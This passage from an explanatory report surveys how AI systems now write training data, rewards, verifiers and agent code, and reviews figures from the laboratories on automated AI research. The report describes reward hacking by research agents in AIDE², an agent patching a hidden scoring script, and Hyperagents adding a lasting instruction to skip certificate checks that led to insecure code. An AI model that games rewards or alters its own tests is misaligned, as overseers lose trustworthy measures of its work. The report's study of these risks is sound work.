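Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, also moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved one score by up to 8. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under the same conditions, the apparent gains from reinforcement learning were within the range of chance variation in the original model's scores.

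How much results vary between seeds can depend on the measure. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested one unchanged model with three seeds. The model's pass@8 ranged from 55.0% to 61.7%, but its average accuracy over eight attempts ranged only from 34.0% to 35.3%.

Accounting for luck in training requires training the model again, not just repeating the test. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a new reward raised the average score from 51.6% to 53.4% over three training runs, but the scores for each method had a standard deviation of about 2 points. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a small but more convincing gain over GRPO of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points in three pairs of runs with matching seeds.

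Few studies can do enough runs to settle how much depends on engineering. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that it would have needed about 11 runs of each method to confirm a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) carried out about 240 runs with Qwen2.5 models, mostly comparing forms of preference tuning. None of the alternatives reliably beat DPO, the standard method. Li estimates that model size accounted for about 50 points on school arithmetic, the general type of training for about 10, and the exact loss function for about 1.

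The last figure is misleading because a bad choice could lower the score by far more. One loss function, SimPO, scored 11.5 points below the standard method on a 1.5-billion-weight model but was the best of those tested at 7 billion. Li's version of CISPO, the rule that worked well for Khatri and colleagues, reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 19.6% to 0.15%.

The estimate for model size is also uncertain, because changing the marking rule alone made as much difference as Li attributes to size. The untrained 3-billion-weight model scored 10.7% when its answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when they didn't.

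### Small fixes, large failures

On one reading, these results favour the experience view. The corrected ratio, the cap and the 32-bit final layer contain no knowledge of mathematics, take little code and should work for any subject. The learning rate could vary threefold without much effect. Some fixes also have substitutes. Song and colleagues, who trained small models with one loss for every stage, found that mixing earlier training text into reinforcement learning preserved the models' other knowledge without much loss of mathematical accuracy. None of the KL penalties they tried achieved both results.

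Supporters of the design view can reply that a small fix may still decide whether there is any result at all. On the schedule Tang and colleagues used for the trillion-weight model, a collapse at step 800 would have come just as the length limit first doubled. The model would never have practised the long reasoning behind its best scores. Small fixes can also take a lot of computing to find, as Khatri and colleagues' work shows.

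Both readings are partly right. The fixes added almost no knowledge of how to solve problems, so the model still had to learn that from its attempts and their rewards. Without the fixes, though, it would have learned much less from those attempts. Stable training also can't make up for a bad reward, and in closed loops tuning only delayed the collapse.

Scale seems to reduce the need for some kinds of engineering but not others. The larger Ring model no longer needed a special reward to organise its reasoning, but precise arithmetic mattered more for Khatri and colleagues' larger model, probably because it was a mixture of experts. Many of the largest models use that design, so numerical fixes may become more important as models grow. Nobody has tested this directly by publishing a repeat of the trillion-weight run without the numerical fixes.

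## Whether AI can take over the human part

AI systems now write some of the training data, rewards and training software that people used to produce by hand, but they still need a way to determine which version is better. How much of the human part they have taken over therefore depends on who sets the goal, who runs the test of progress, and whether the system can change that test.

### Writing the training data

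Models already help select training data, as the filter behind FineWeb-Edu did. Craw4LLM, a system by Yang and colleagues, selects web pages before they are downloaded. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while downloading only 21% of the pages.

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, trains a model to write text for its own fine-tuning:

1. The model reads a passage and writes training text based on it, such as a list of the passage's implications.
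2. Fine-tuning on that text produces an updated copy of the model.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to the best scores.

After fine-tuning on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Two rounds of SEAL raised this to 47.0%, slightly above its score with text written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The facts came from the passages, so this gain is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The model took over writing the training text, but the researchers still chose the passages and tested it on questions with known answers. The model also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

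### Writing the reward

Eureka, a 2023 system by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, used GPT-4 to write reward code for simulated robots. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a robot controller with each one and measured how well the robot did the task. GPT-4 used the results to write the next batch. Across 29 simulated environments, its reward functions worked better than those written by human experts on 83% of tasks.

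GPT-4 designed the reward that robots learned from, but people still set the goal by writing the measure of success. For a running robot, that measure might be its speed, while GPT-4 worked out how to reward balance and smooth movement along the way.

Open-ended writing has no such measure. In *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system revises its own verifier instead. The verifier is a program that scores an answer on several criteria. It finds a weakness in a draft, guides one repair and checks whether the repaired version is better. From time to time, a model proposes new verifiers based on what happened in earlier tasks.

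To choose between verifiers, the researchers use pairs of answers that differ in one respect. One answer is intact, and the other has a deliberate flaw, such as an unsupported claim or missing content. Each verifier gets a score based on the kind of flaw it handles worst:

score = 2 × (share of pairs judged correctly for that kind of flaw) − 1

Suppose one verifier judges 95%, 90% and 55% of pairs correctly for three kinds of flaw, and another judges 78%, 76% and 74%. The first has the higher average, but it scores only 0.10, compared with 0.48 for the second, so the system picks the second. (Xu and colleagues also divide the score by four, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

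A new verifier has to score higher than the current one on the same pairs, so it can't do so by lowering the standard. However, the pairs only test for the flaws they contain, and real drafts may have others. External judges preferred the system's answers to the same model's ordinary answers 59.0% of the time for an 8-billion-weight model and 57.2% for a 27-billion-weight one. Most of the gain came from repairing the current draft, and less came from updating the verifier.

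### Rewriting the software

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes. In one case, engineers chose an operation used in training Gemini and wrote the test, and AlphaEvolve sped up the operation by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Judging by these figures, the operation had taken up only about 5% of training time.

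Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a more ambitious system called AIDE², from the company Weco AI. It rewrites the program around a model, which decides what the model tries next and what it remembers, while the model's weights stay the same. The system has two loops:

- **Inner loop.** A research agent works on tasks such as training a machine-learning model, within a fixed budget. It can see its score on a public test and chooses one solution to submit.
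- **Outer loop.** A second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades on hidden tests, then proposes a rewrite. The system keeps the rewrite only if its average hidden grade beats the best so far.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tests. Two repeat runs kept two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run matched or beat Weco's agent on four other benchmarks. One of these involved a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem not used to choose the rewrites.

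The original research agent always built on its best attempt. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts also contain a short summary instead of the full history, which makes them 7 to 50 times shorter.

The final agent also did less reward hacking. On 38 tests of speeding up code for graphics processors, it hacked the reward in 32%, compared with 55% for the original agent and 39% for Weco's. The difference between the final agent and Weco's is only three tests.

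The word "self" needs some care here because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the main run. That agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. People also chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite.

Even so, the system could affect how one task was scored. The task's hidden scoring script failed every test case if any one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But an agent that can repair a scoring script may also be able to weaken one. Fewer crashes could also explain some of the rise in the grade, though they wouldn't explain the gains on the other benchmarks.

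### One model in every role

*AIDE²* used hidden tests to decide which changes to keep. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the model itself. Their method, MASS, uses Qwen3.6-27B to solve research tasks, judge the results and improve the way it works.

Copies of the model work as a team, following a plan that sets out each copy's role, what it should report and the order in which the copies work. The model compares the results of different plans and keeps rewriting the best one. It then uses the best plan to attempt each task 18 times, ranks the results and fine-tunes on up to 15 of the top attempts. The updated model fills all the roles in the next cycle.

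After one cycle, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original on three new tasks, and after two cycles it won 69.9%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged these comparisons but were not used in the training. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the score rose from 28.7% to 31.8%. Agreement between the model's own judgements and those of the outside judges rose from 73% to 93%, even though the model had trained only on solving tasks. Qi and colleagues saw a similar improvement in judgement with logic puzzles.

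MASS comes close to a closed loop because the model alone decides which attempts to learn from. However, the model also runs programs, whose errors and results give it outside information. Researchers chose the fields, and GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks. The evidence for the larger gain in the second cycle comes from just three tasks, and two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would last. In *Mind the Gap*, the benefit of filtering had almost disappeared after two or three rounds.

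| System | What AI writes | What tests the result | Can the system change the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training text | Questions with known answers | No |
| Eureka | Reward code | A human-written measure of success | No |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Verifiers | Fixed pairs of intact and flawed answers | It can change the verifier, but not the pairs |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | An automatic test chosen by engineers | No |
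| AIDE² | The program around a model | Hidden tests | Not by design, but it patched one scoring script |
| MASS | Plans and training examples | The model's own judgement | Yes, because its judgement changes with training |

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much of its own work the company has handed to AI. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

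Claude did best when people had already defined the goal. In one recurring test, models had to speed up code for training a small AI model while still passing correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. These figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they don't mean real training became 52 times faster.

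Claude agents also worked on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

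By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Leading" means it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

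Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many methods used in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, a position close to the pretraining view. He also published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%.

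In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) interprets the same data as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

The acceleration came as AI was doing more of the work of building AI, but the timing doesn't show that AI caused it. More computing, better data and new ideas from people could also lower the loss, as could adding more code to the training text, because the test consists only of code. Pachocki's post suggests that there could conceivably be a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. If AI produced those advances, it would be improving the stage that, on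 the pretraining view, gives a model most of its abilities.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is weaker at choosing goals than at pursuing them. To measure this, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestions better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

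These moments favoured the models because Anthropic had picked cases where the researcher's choice could be improved. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat that choice only about 20% of the time. Assuming every decision is one of these two kinds, about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be ones that could be improved for the best model to match them overall.

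Poor judgement could do the most damage in a system like MASS, where the model selects what it learns from. If a model rated its own output above better work by people, it could reject improvements and train the same bias into the next version.

### Improving the ability to improve

A system can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Suppose the first round of changes adds 5 points. If each later round adds 10% less than the one before, the total gain can never exceed 50 points. If each round adds 10% more, progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it.

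Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, use "recursive self-improvement" only for systems that also revise the procedure they use to improve. Repeatedly rewriting an agent doesn't qualify by itself. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later changes, but it found no study establishing that improvement reliably accelerates.

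Weco tested this directly by putting an agent that AIDE² had discovered in charge of further rewriting and comparing it with Weco's own human-built agent, in three runs each. The average final grades were almost the same, 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

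MASS provides more positive evidence. In 64% of comparisons, the original model did better with plans written by the version trained for one cycle than with its own. The same model carried out both sets of plans, so the difference came from better planning. Lee and colleagues also found that a stronger outside model discovered successful plans much sooner, which suggests that Qwen's ability to improve its plans still limited the process.

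Choosing which version of an agent to build on is also difficult. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score on coding tests doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement, so a system that always keeps the highest scorer could discard a version that would have led to better ones. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that improvement must level off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. It hypothesizes that an agent could enlarge this set by rewriting its tools, even if the model's weights never change.

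### A smaller share of the work, or a different one?

The human share may be shrinking even if AI doesn't have great ideas. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and AI is already very good at this work. One person can set a goal and let agents run hundreds of experiments. Judgement may follow the same course as coding, since models have become better at choosing next steps and MASS made its model a better judge without training it to judge. The lists of human contributions to AlphaGo Zero and Ring-Zero would then show what people had to do at the time, and the list could be shorter for each new system.

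People still set the goals and most of the tests in these systems, and those choices have large effects. In AIDE², one grading rule determined which seven of the 99 rewrites were kept. As systems get better at raising a score, flaws in the score matter more, so better AI can increase the need for good tests. A system that can revise its own criteria may also raise its score without getting better at the task.

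Mistakes in a test can keep affecting a system after the test ends. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on Hyperagents, a system that can modify both an agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. When researchers gave it tasks involving websites with untrusted security certificates, it added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on clean tasks.

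A small share of the work can also take up most of the time. If people do a share h of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If people do 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% fifty times faster, the project goes about 14 times faster, but the human part now takes up about 72% of the time. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 20 times, while handing half of the remaining human work to the original AI would raise it to about 22 times. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck. Developers who want to move faster therefore have a strong incentive to let AI set goals and run tests too, whether or not it is ready.
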